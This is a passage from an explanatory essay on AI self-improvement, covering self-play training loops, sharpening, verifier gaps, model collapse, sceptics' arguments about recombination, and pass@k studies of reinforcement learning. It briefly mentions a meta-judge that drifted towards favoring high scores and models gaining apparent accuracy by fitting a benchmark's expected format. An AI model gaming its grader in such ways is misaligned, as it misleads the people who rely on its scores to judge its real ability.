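proposer's reward = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 otherwise

The proposer receives a reward of 0.875 for a task the solver completes in one of eight attempts, 0.125 for a task it completes in seven, and nothing for a task it always or never completes. This keeps tasks near the limit of what the solver can do.

Training started from a single trivial program that returns its input. A 7-billion-parameter coding model then improved from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics benchmarks, though this training used only code, and from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming. Its combined average was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. Gains increased with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. They also depended on which model was trained. Llama 3.1 8B gained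 only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from human-written problems.

R-Zero applies a similar scheme to mathematics questions in ordinary language, for which no program computes the answer. According to *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the solver answers each question many times, and its most common answer counts as correct. The questioner gets the highest reward when that answer comes up half the time. The solver then trains on questions whose most common answer came up between 30% and 80% of the time.

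Li and colleagues ran this loop for ten rounds on a model with 4 billion parameters. Its average on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.2% to 49.1% by the third round, then fell to 34.6% by the tenth, far below where it started. They found two causes:

- *Invalid questions.* The share of well-posed questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Among questions that passed the voting filter it was only 27.6%. A contradictory question produces scattered answers, and a filter that looks only at votes can't distinguish it from a hard one.
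- *Repetition.* Three types of question made up 59.5% of a sample from the fifth round. R-Zero penalizes questions with similar wording, but the model had learned to rephrase the same question.

To test the effect of invalid questions, they trained one model on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and another on the same set after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired the invalid ones. The first model scored 46.5%, hardly better than the untrained model, and the second scored 49.9%.

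Their remedy, R-Quest, first teaches the solver to recognize invalid questions, using examples that GPT-5.6 Sol had labeled. A frozen copy of the base model then rejects repeated types of question. With these changes, the average reached 51.9% in the tenth round and never collapsed. This is the longest successful run among these experiments, but its gains did not compound. The model had already reached 51.6% within five rounds, and the next five added only 0.3 points. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) describes a general form of this plateau, in which a loop has used up what it can learn from its own questions and further training only makes the model imitate itself.

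Other successors change where the tasks come from and how the right answer is determined. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) compares several of them, including Agent0, whose solver can use tools, and SPICE, which works from documents. *Spatial-Zero* (2026) extends the idea to questions about three-dimensional scenes.

| System | Source of tasks | What fixes the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Programs the model writes | Running the program |
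| Spatial-Zero | 3D scenes the model builds | Geometry |
| SPICE | Questions the model writes about documents | The document |
| R-Zero | Mathematics questions the model writes | The solver's majority vote |
| Agent0 | Tasks for a solver with tools | The solver's majority vote |

Some loops keep improving for more than a few rounds. In *MM-Zero* (2026), a model writes code that draws images and then trains on questions about them. Its score on visual mathematics rose from 50.7% to 54.1% in three rounds, and average accuracy was still rising in the fifth, when the experiment ended. Five rounds are too few to show whether such gains last, because performance can peak and then fall, as R-Zero's did after its third round.

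### Sharpening

R-Zero's early gains need an explanation, because the model improved for three rounds using only its own votes. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) call the mechanism sharpening, which means moving probability towards answers that a model already rates highly, without outside information. The rating can be a grade, a vote or the probability that the model gives the whole answer.

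Suppose a model gives three possible answers to a question probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Squaring these gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing each by their sum, 0.38, turns them back into probabilities:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| After one sharpening | 66% | 24% | 11% |
| After two | 87% | 11% | 2% |

If A is right, accuracy on this question rises from 50% to 87%. If B is right, it falls from 30% to 11%. Suppose the model faces many such questions, and A is right on 60% of them and B on the rest. Average accuracy goes from 42% to 49%, then to 56%. With more repetitions it approaches but never exceeds 60%, the share of questions on which the model's favorite answer was right at the start. Accuracy rises quickly at first and then levels off, much like the measured curves.

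Squaring is what reinforcement learning does in one simple case. With a reward r and a drift penalty of strength β, the best possible new model gives each answer a probability proportional to

p₀ × exp(r/β)

If the reward is the model's own log-probability, log p₀, and β is 1, the trained model's distribution over answers is proportional to p₀². A smaller β gives a higher power and a sharper distribution. Developers can also get this effect without training by sampling answers in proportion to a power of their original probability.

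A language model needs training to give the answers it already rates highest because it chooses one token at a time, and the most likely first token need not begin the most likely answer. Suppose 60% of answers begin with "Since" and then split evenly among ten continuations, while 40% begin with "Let" and continue in the same way about 90% of the time. Choosing the most likely token at each step leads to an answer with a probability of 6%, although an answer beginning with "Let" has a probability of about 36%. Calculating the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most probable answer can require an infeasible search.

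Huang and colleagues tested this by generating 50 answers to each question and keeping the one with the highest probability. Across seven models and six tasks, this method often beat choosing the most likely token at each step. A model trained on the selected answers kept much of the benefit without generating 50 answers each time.

The method only works if the good answer turns up among the samples, a condition called coverage. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand has only about a 5% chance of appearing among 50 samples. Huang and colleagues prove that a version with reinforcement learning can overcome this limit by deliberately exploring unusual answers, but this version still favors whatever the model rated highest, even if it is wrong.

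### When the generation-verification gap closes

Sharpening pays as long as a model judges answers better than it produces them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this generation-verification gap as

gap = accuracy of the answers the verifier accepts − accuracy of all answers

In one study, base models of many sizes each generated 128 answers to every question and then judged their own answers. Filtering by these judgments made the smallest models' answers no better, and sometimes worse. Among larger models, the gain from filtering, as a share of the room left for improvement, grew with the computing used in pretraining. On this measure, self-improvement builds on pretraining and can't easily replace it.

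The type of task matters just as much. On trivia questions, the gap was below one percentage point for every model in the Qwen 2 family, including the largest, which answered 41% correctly. A model that can't give the date of a treaty can't check a proposed date either. Sudoku should produce a larger gap because checking a finished grid is much easier than filling one in, but the check still requires some skill. On four-by-four puzzles, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 2% and had no gap. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 9%, and 26% of the answers it accepted were right.

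Repeated training closes the gap between the accuracy of all a model's answers and the accuracy of those a judge accepts. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 10 are right, 9 are wrong but convincing, and 81 are plainly wrong. If the judge accepts the right answers and the convincing wrong ones, 10 of the 19 accepted answers are right. Accuracy rises from 10% to 53%, a gap of 43 points. The model trains on these 19 answers and learns to produce only those two kinds, in the same proportions. In the next round the same judge accepts every answer, so the gap is zero and accuracy stays at 53%.

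Song and colleagues found this pattern on school mathematics. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The variety of the models' answers also fell. Pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts, rose with training for small k and fell for large k, so the models became more dependable on a first try but lost some rare correct solutions. Part of the apparent improvement came from models learning to write answers in the format the benchmark expected.

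A better verifier widens the gap again. When Song and colleagues had one model judge another's answers, the gap grew with the verifier's size and shrank as the answering model got larger. Accepting only answers that passed three different self-checks also widened the gap, to 3.7 points for the largest Qwen 2 model, compared with at most 2.5 for any single check. These results support improving the judge in every round, as the meta-judge was supposed to do. In Absolute Zero, by contrast, Python detects a convincing wrong answer as easily as a clumsy one, so the reward stays accurate as the solver improves.

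### Can a closed loop create information?

A more fundamental objection holds that self-improvement can't create information that a model did not already have. It rests on a theorem, the data-processing inequality. Let M be some fact about the world, D the data a model learned from, and Y anything the model produces from D alone. Then

I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; D)

Mutual information, I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality holds for any processing, so if the training data contain nothing about which of two coins is biased, no amount of reasoning over those data will reveal it.

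Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, add a second argument, about the training itself. Let a successor R learn to predict text sampled from its predecessor Q. Its average loss is

loss = H(Q) + KL(Q‖R)

The first term is the unpredictability of Q's own text, which R can't change. The second measures how far R is from Q and is zero only when they are identical. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy of Q, so this kind of self-training leaves the model unchanged. A model with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% keeps them forever.

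That result assumes an unlimited supply of text. With a limited sample, the successor also copies the accidents of the sample, and rare answers that happen to be missing from it disappear for good. This is one form of model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy when models train repeatedly on model-written data. Zenil and colleagues calculate it for a simple case. Let diversity be V = 1 − Σp², the chance that two random answers differ. If each generation learns only from N samples of the last, then on average

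V in the next generation = (1 − 1/N) × V

The model above starts with a diversity of 0.62. With 100 samples per generation, average diversity falls to 0.23 after 100 generations, and eventually only one answer remains, which need not be the favorite. In this simple case, each answer's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share, which is 20% for C. Sharpening also reduces variety, but it always moves towards the answers the model rates highest, because it uses a reward, which pure imitation lacks.

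Keeping old data or mixing in outside data can prevent collapse. In Zenil and colleagues' model, the outside share can shrink towards zero as long as its total influence grows without limit. With outside shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the trained model's original error vanishes, but with shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of it remains. *G-Zero* (2026), which extends self-play to open-ended writing, treats strict filtering as essential to avoid collapse.

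The information argument is correct but rules out much less than it seems to, partly because computation makes implicit information usable. The number 8,051 determines its factors, but most people have to compute them to learn that they are 83 and 97. Similarly, the rules of chess determine the best move in every position, and AlphaZero extracted knowledge that the rules already implied by playing millions of games. The data-processing inequality limits what a system can learn from its data, but it doesn't determine how far below that limit the system is now. Huang and colleagues make the same point about sharpening, which in their view brings out "hidden knowledge" that is hard to reach.

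The other reply is that a checker adds information from outside the model. When Python runs a program, the output may contradict the model's prediction, and the prediction has no effect on the result. But Python and proof checkers mostly save computation, because a perfect reasoner could work out their results from the rules of the language or the logic. They also correct a real model's mistakes about those rules. An experiment adds more, because no amount of computation on old data could supply a new measurement. Only experiments, therefore, raise the limit on what an AI can discover about the world.

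However, a checker's verdict may carry very little information. A pass or fail carries at most one bit. At a success rate of 10% it carries about 0.47 bits on average, and at one in ten thousand only 0.0015. Detailed feedback carries more, but models don't always use it. In *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), models had up to ten attempts at each problem, with explanations of their errors from a second model that could see the correct answer. On AIME competition problems, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3%, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that an answer was wrong. But every model stopped short of the accuracy it would have reached by using all the feedback. These models revised their answers within a conversation and did not train on the feedback, so the result shows only that good information can go unused. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues,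 2026) reports that a model's attempts to correct itself without outside evidence can make its answers worse.

Zenil and colleagues accept both replies. They count self-play, theorem proving and program optimization as open loops, because something other than the model determines what succeeds. They claim in their subtitle that self-improvement is not near without "symbolic model synthesis", but they define this broadly as building and testing explicit structures such as programs, equations or causal models. They say frontier developers are already adopting approaches that incorporate it. Their argument therefore counts against a model that only imitates or grades itself, but hardly against one that trains on programs it has run.

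### How much people still supply

None of these loops is free of human input. Yang and colleagues' ladder shows what people still have to provide while training is under way:

| Level | What people still supply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | An answer, test or preference for every task | Answer keys for R1-Zero, ratings for RLHF |
| L1 | Criteria or judgments for a reusable judge | The reward model in RLHF |
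| L2 | Tasks and environments, but few verdicts | Majority voting on human-written problems |
| L3 | Broad goals, limits and a starting point | Absolute Zero, R-Zero |
| L4 | Intentions, safety limits and independent oversight | An ideal in which model, rewards and tasks develop together |

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is on the lowest level because every new problem needed a known answer, even though a program did the grading. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* falls between L1 and L2 because the model does the grading but learned to grade from human rankings. Even at L3, people supplied the pretraining text, the programming language and the benchmarks used to measure improvement.

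R-Zero and Absolute Zero involve the same level of human work, but R-Zero uses the solver's votes to check answers, while Absolute Zero uses Python. How long a loop can keep improving therefore depends less on the amount of human work than on whether something outside the model can detect its mistakes.

L4 makes this harder because the judge has to change along with the model. Zenil and colleagues consider this the difficult case for open-ended self-improvement, and the meta-judge that came to favor high scores is a small example of the problem. In mathematics the judge can stay the same, since a stronger prover doesn't need a new definition of proof. But a judge of business plans would have to improve as the plans did, and only the businesses' results could show whether the judge had improved.

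## What it means to say that a model only recombines what it has

Sharpening moves probability towards answers that a model already rates highly. Many critics believe that language models never do much more than this, and that even their impressive answers only recombine what people wrote. This criticism includes several claims, some much easier to defend than others.

### Four grades of novelty

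The claims differ in how much they allow a system to add to what it already has.

| Grade | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Gives a stored answer | Reciting the textbook proof that √2 is irrational |
| Selection | Gives the better of its possible answers more often | Solving a problem in nine attempts out of ten instead of three |
| Composition | Combines known skills or facts in a new way | Proving a theorem by joining two lemmas that nobody had connected |
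| Invention | Forms a concept or method that is no composition of old ones | Évariste Galois's use of groups of symmetries to show which equations have a formula for their solutions |

People who say that a model "only recombines" what it has usually mean that it can combine existing pieces but cannot invent new ones. But people also use the phrase to mean that the model only retrieves or selects, which is a much harsher criticism.

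Saying that training only selects from what a model could already produce is informative only with a limit on the number of attempts, because a language model gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability, including a proof of any provable theorem. If its chance of writing a correct proof, in any wording, is one in a thousand, then 5,000 attempts will almost certainly include one, and training only has to make that success more common. If the chance is one in 10^30, no feasible amount of sampling is likely to produce a proof, so a model that learns to write one has done more than select.

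The philosopher Margaret Boden draws a related distinction in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009). She argues that creativity takes three forms, all of which AI can model. *Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as in a poetic image or an analogy. *Exploratory* creativity finds new possibilities within an established way of thinking, such as a new opening in chess. *Transformational* creativity changes the rules of that way of thinking, making previously impossible ideas possible. For example, when mathematicians dropped Euclid's postulate about parallel lines, they could describe spaces in which the angles of a triangle don't add up to 180 degrees.

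Combination and exploration roughly correspond to composition, and transformation to invention. But Boden draws the main boundary between combination and the other two. Her 1998 paper *Creativity and artificial intelligence* groups exploration with transformation and says that each is more like the other than like combination. The geometry example shows why, since dropping a postulate is a tiny change to a list of postulates. It looks like invention to someone working inside Euclid's system, but like exploration to someone comparing possible systems. Whether an idea counts as invention therefore depends on which elements and operations one assumes at the start.

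### What the sceptics deny

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks and now chairs the startup AMI Labs, has the most detailed objection to language models themselves. In an interview, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he argues as follows:

1. Solving a new problem takes search. A system must look for an output that passes some test.
2. A pure language model writes one token after another and does not search. Systems that generate many answers and pick the best do search, but in a "very primitive" way.
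3. Good search works on an abstract representation that leaves out whatever nobody can predict. The gas law PV = nRT predicts a gas's pressure from its volume, quantity and temperature, and ignores the position of every molecule.
4. Text prediction succeeds without this kind of abstraction because the next word comes from a finite list. The method works badly for video, where too many details are unpredictable.
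5. Developers therefore have to train language models for every kind of situation, and the models fail on unusual ones.

LeCun thinks that much of science is finding good representations, so he doesn't think present language models can invent. He also thinks a pure language model can't reliably combine what it knows into a plan for an unfamiliar situation. Few leading systems in 2026 are pure in this sense. Even R1-Zero rechecked its own steps, which is a kind of search within one answer. His remaining objection is that these systems search over words when they should search over abstractions.

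LeCun held to his view in 2026. In July he called language models useful and good with symbols but unable to reach real intelligence, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. In October he said in Seoul that they do well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). But the proof of an open conjecture does not seem predictable. LeCun may only mean that each symbol comes from a finite list, in which case predictability does not limit which problems a model can solve. His other evidence is that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours, while no company has built a car that drives itself everywhere. The gap is real, but the teenager's training also includes many years of seeing and moving.

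François Chollet, the creator of the ARC-AGI puzzles, objects to treating skill as intelligence. His 2019 definition, which Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) quote in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, equates intelligence with "skill-acquisition efficiency". It accounts for a system's initial knowledge, the amount of experience it had and how different the new tasks are. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at chess, one after 100 games and the other after ten million. They are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent by this definition.

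Chollet argues that enough practice can produce skill at any fixed task, so a high score on familiar tasks is weak evidence of intelligence. Unfamiliar tasks keep arising, and a general system has to master them from little experience. According to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*, he compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones. He thinks the world's apparent novelty comes from a few recurring building blocks, and that intelligence consists in extracting them and recombining them to fit a new situation. He argued that earlier language models could not do this recombining on the spot.

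In 2024 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast what would change his mind: a "critical mass" of cases in which a model adapts to a task that is truly new relative to its training data. Several results since then bear on this test:

- In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the first ARC-AGI puzzles. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's statement that this was an ability to adapt "never seen before in the GPT-family models".
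- ARC-AGI-2 requires a system to combine concepts in new ways. The Decoder put o3 at 1–2%. In the 2026 competition the winning entry scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.
- ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games with no stated rules or goals. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026, and 99.9% with different supporting software, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

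*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a smaller, openly available model that reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. The model tested guesses about a game's rules with short series of moves, then kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs. Nobody trained it on the test games. This is composition during the task, and it is quite close to what Chollet asked for.

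*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes Astra's higher score to the supporting software and notes that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the launch. But according to ARC Prize, that software kept the model's earlier reasoning available between moves, so it supplied memory rather than knowledge of the games. A more serious limitation is that ARC Prize counts actions only from the start of each game, while Chollet's definition also takes earlier experience into account. Astra was trained on far more text than any person could read, so the result shows efficient learning within a game but not over the model's whole history.

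In 2026, after the Astra result, Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and moved his forecast for AGI earlier, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). He can no longer deny that present systems are capable of composition in abstract games. His standard for AGI is still higher than the one used here, which only requires matching skilled people's performance. ARC Prize defines AGI as acquiring *any* human skill as efficiently as a person does.

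The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since he wrote *Deep Learning* in late 2017 that neural networks need other techniques to reach AGI. He mainly wants to add symbolic world models, which are explicit descriptions of things and rules that a program can manipulate. He expects systems without them to be unreliable, except where a checker catches their mistakes.

In September, Marcus accepted in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that Astra was a real advance. ARC Prize had found that it turned the games into compact logical rules and made up its own shorthand for planning moves, and Marcus called this "extraordinarily" vindicating. Whether it vindicates him depends on how Astra works, and outsiders know little about that, as he says himself. If OpenAI built in a separate symbolic component, Marcus was right that neural networks need one. If a neural network learned to write the shorthand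 through training alone, the finding counts against him, because the network acquired symbolic models without the addition he thought necessary.

Marcus reacted similarly to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but credits much of it to a mathematician's guidance, the proof checker Lean and a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics. He had not heard of any new concept or technique in the proof. His thesis is unchanged, though he now accepts that models can combine what they have when a program can check the work. He doubts that they can do so reliably elsewhere, and he has not seen them invent anything.

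### Four hard cases

Chess engines play moves that surprise grandmasters. Those moves were always legal, and even an untrained network gives every legal move some probability. In that sense an engine only selects from moves it already had, as every human player does. AlphaZero learned in training to judge which moves were worth examining and which positions were good. It could do neither at the start, and no person supplied those judgments.

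Evolution changes copies of existing DNA, and the copies that reproduce best spread. Bacteria and eagles use the same four DNA letters, so one could call a wing a rearrangement of old parts. A gene 300 letters long has 4^300, or about 10^180, possible sequences, far too many to search blindly. Evolution can still find useful ones because selection keeps small improvements and later changes build on them. This process produced human brains, so variation and selection can lead to invention, though it took billions of years.

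A mathematician who joins known lemmas seems to be composing what already exists. Formally, a proof that uses Galois's groups does the same, since every formal proof is a chain of permitted steps from axioms. Mathematical definitions are abbreviations, so anyone can replace the word "group" with its definition in terms of sets and operations. The proof remains valid, but it can become enormously longer. If the first of 40 definitions uses a basic notion twice, and each later definition uses the previous one twice, writing out the last in full takes 2^40, or about a trillion, copies of the basic notion.

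Similarly, a processor has a limited set of simple instructions, and a calculator, a weather simulation and a chess engine are all long lists of them. Someone can know every instruction without knowing how to write the chess engine.

In each case, the result counts as a recombination if the elements are small enough. If saying that a model only recombines what it has means no more than this, it is true of Galois as well as of language models, and nothing could refute it. It also gives no reason to expect that models will fall short of people. Aaronson (2026) makes fun of this kind of slogan in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. "Stochastic parrots" is a dismissive name for language models, coined in 2021, but a model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis is not limited in any way that matters to mathematics.

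### Versions that could turn out false

To make predictions from the claim that a model only recombines what it has, its proponents must first specify which elements count as ones the model already has, how deeply it may combine them, and how many attempts it gets.

| Version of the charge | What it predicts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Models only retrieve | Failure wherever the training data lack the answer | Success on new problems |
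| Training only improves selection | No success on problems the base model fails in, say, a million attempts | A trained model that solves such problems reliably |
| Models only compose a few steps | A steep fall in success when tasks need longer combinations than those in training | Steady success as the combinations get longer |
| Models never invent | Every result rests on concepts already in the literature | A model's new concept that makes other, unrelated problems easier |

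The version about retrieval is false, because retrieval alone can't explain success on ARC's unpublished puzzles or a proof that nobody had found before. Experiments on RLVR test the version about selection. Marcus makes the last version of the claim when he says the Riemann proof contains no new concept, and mathematicians can check this as they work through the proof.

Simple arithmetic gives the version about depth some support. If each step of a task is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, ten steps all succeed 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% and 1,000 steps 0.004%. But if the model or a tool notices 99 of every 100 errors and repeats the step, the chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly rises to about 90%. A limit on depth is therefore most likely where errors go unnoticed. This fits Marcus's expectation that models will do best on checkable tasks, but it doesn't support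 a fixed limit that applies everywhere.

It also matters who chose the test, and when. The AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), says that for three decades people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He argues that one can therefore no longer suspect, as one could before November 2026, that the famous problems AI had solved just happened to be easy for it. Sceptics can also name a test in advance. Chollet named his condition in 2024 and revised his forecast as the results came in.

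His critics could reply that a harder ARC test appears whenever AI solves the last one. Replacing a solved test is reasonable as long as its maker concedes that AI has the ability it was meant to measure. Case and Danger write in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that the planned ARC-AGI-4 would test open-ended innovation. That would move the series from composition towards invention.

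### Is invention just deep composition?

Defenders of present methods can admit that models recombine and still deny that this limits them. In their view, people who invent something also combine old elements, only more deeply and with better judgment. One of LeCun's own examples of a new representation supports them. Putting the Sun at the center explained why planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky, but only the arrangement was new, since the Sun, the Earth and the idea of an orbit were all familiar.

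Storing a useful combination of operations as a single operation could make long solutions practical to find. Suppose a system has ten basic operations, and a problem's solution takes twelve of them in a row, so there are 10^12 sequences to try. Now suppose the solution is one four-step routine used three times, and the system has already found that routine on an easier problem, where there were only 10^4 sequences to try. If it stores the routine as an eleventh operation, the solution takes three steps instead of twelve, and there are 11^3 = 1,331 sequences of that length. The routine is composed of old operations, so it adds nothing that was impossible before, but it reduces the search from a trillion sequences to about eleven thousand, including those tried to find the routine. New concepts in mathematics often help similarly.

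Sceptics answer that almost all the difficulty lies in finding the right combination. LeCun recalls the General Problem Solver, a 1950s program whose makers thought that search could solve any problem with a checkable answer, but overlooked how fast the possibilities multiply. A salesman who must visit 20 cities and return home has about 6 × 10^16 possible round trips, which a computer could check in two years at a billion a second. With 25 cities, it would need almost ten million years. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, make the same point against Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who hold that a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The researchers reply that people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems.

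The objection that there are too many combinations to search is strong against blind combination but weaker against systems that learn where to look. AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining far fewer positions because it had learned from the exact results of millions of games which moves to ignore. The disagreement about language models is therefore over whether they can learn to judge equally well in fields where feedback is scarcer, and on problems far from anything people have written about.

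*Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (2026), an essay on creativity, gives one reason for doubt, arguing that how a system built its representations matters as well as what they represent. Two networks might give identical answers even if one has separate, reusable parts and the other is a tangle that works only as a whole. If language models are tangled in this way, they should do well on a task but fail when one element of it changes, a prediction researchers can test.

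Sceptics also say that people still choose the problems. LeCun expects scientists to direct AI for a long time, much as a supervisor directs a doctoral student. His reason is that people use these tools for their own ends, which supports keeping people in control but doesn't show that a machine couldn't choose well. He even sketches how a machine could be curious, by trying actions whose results it can't yet predict and then correcting its model. Uncertainty alone is a poor guide, since an agent that followed it could watch coin tosses forever. Difficulty is also a poor guide. Absolute Zero rewards its proposer for tasks that the solver sometimes fails, whether or not anyone would want the answer.

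## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities the base model lacked

Premise 3 is that training on good signals creates new ability, but sceptics say RLVR only selects among answers the model could already give. To test this, researchers give a base model and its trained version many attempts at the same problems and compare which problems each solves at least once.

### Counting successes over many attempts

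If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts is about 64%. A benchmark's pass@k is the average, over its problems, of the chance of at least one success in k attempts. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliable a model is, while pass@k for large k measures its coverage, the share of problems it can solve at least once.

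The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and training makes the model much better at one and unable to solve the other:

| | Success per attempt, problem 1 | Success per attempt, problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 56% | 96% |
| Trained model | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is nearly four times as good on a first attempt, but the base model overtakes it at eleven attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes real crossings of the two models' success curves to training that pushes success on some problems towards certainty and lowers it on others. A crossing shows that the trained model has lost coverage overall, but training may still have added abilities. The curves would also cross if the model had learned to solve one new problem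 and lost the ability to solve two old ones.

Lucky guesses can inflate the scores at large k. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so blind guessing succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average and, by the calculation above, would get 64% of the problems right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Repeated failure doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem either, because after n failures in a row its true success rate may still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That limit is 2.3% after 128 failures, and ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million failures in a row.

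A language model gives every string some probability, so "impossible for the base model" can only mean "too rare to find in practice". Most of the experiments below use at most 1,024 attempts.

### Base models that catch up

The best-known evidence for selection comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared Qwen2.5 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B, with versions trained on mathematics with GRPO. They also tested models trained for programming and for mathematics problems with pictures. The trained models did better on a first attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

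The trained models also solved few problems that their starting models had missed. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven. In one batch of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, only one of which its starting model had missed.

Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest school problems in GSM8K and found at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 problems. On the hardest AIME problems, they found one for five of six clear cases. A program is also very unlikely to pass a whole set of tests by luck.

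Longer training widened the difference between reliability and coverage. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
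| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between training steps 150 and 450, first-attempt accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on new ones. The later steps seem to have mostly fitted the model to problems repeated in training, while reducing its coverage. Six different reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Making the trained model's answers more random, to match the base model's variety, did not restore its coverage.

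The test can detect new ability. A model that learned from solutions written by DeepSeek's R1 clearly outperformed its base model at every number of attempts. Those solutions contained methods from outside the model, whereas in RLVR the model learns only from its own answers.

Yue and colleagues suggest why AlphaGo Zero's success does not carry over to language models. There are far more possible texts than moves in a Go position, so a language model that started from random output would practically never earn a reward. Pretraining solves this by steering the model towards sensible answers. But answers far from what pretraining favors are usually nonsense and get no reward, so reinforcement learning rarely moves the model far from where it began.

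### Better reasoning without training

If RLVR only sharpens a base model, sharpening the model directly should work about as well. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by drawing whole answers in proportion to p⁴, where p is the base model's probability for the complete answer. Nobody can list every possible answer to work out those proportions. Their method, power sampling, needs only to compare two answers at a time:

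1. The model writes part of an answer.
2. The program picks a random position, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program decides whether to keep the new version, favoring whichever is more probable.
4. After ten such revisions, the model extends the answer by another block of 192 tokens and the revisions begin again.

In the simplest version, where the model writes its revisions at its normal level of randomness, the chance of keeping a new version is

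min(1, (p_new / p_old)³)

The procedure therefore keeps a revision half as probable as the old text one time in eight. The exponent is 3 rather than 4 because the model already proposes probable text more often. The procedure uses no answer key or training, but it generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary answering.

Karan and Du compared it with GRPO training on mathematics. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and HumanEval is a set of 164 programming tasks. The scores are for a single final answer:

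| | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

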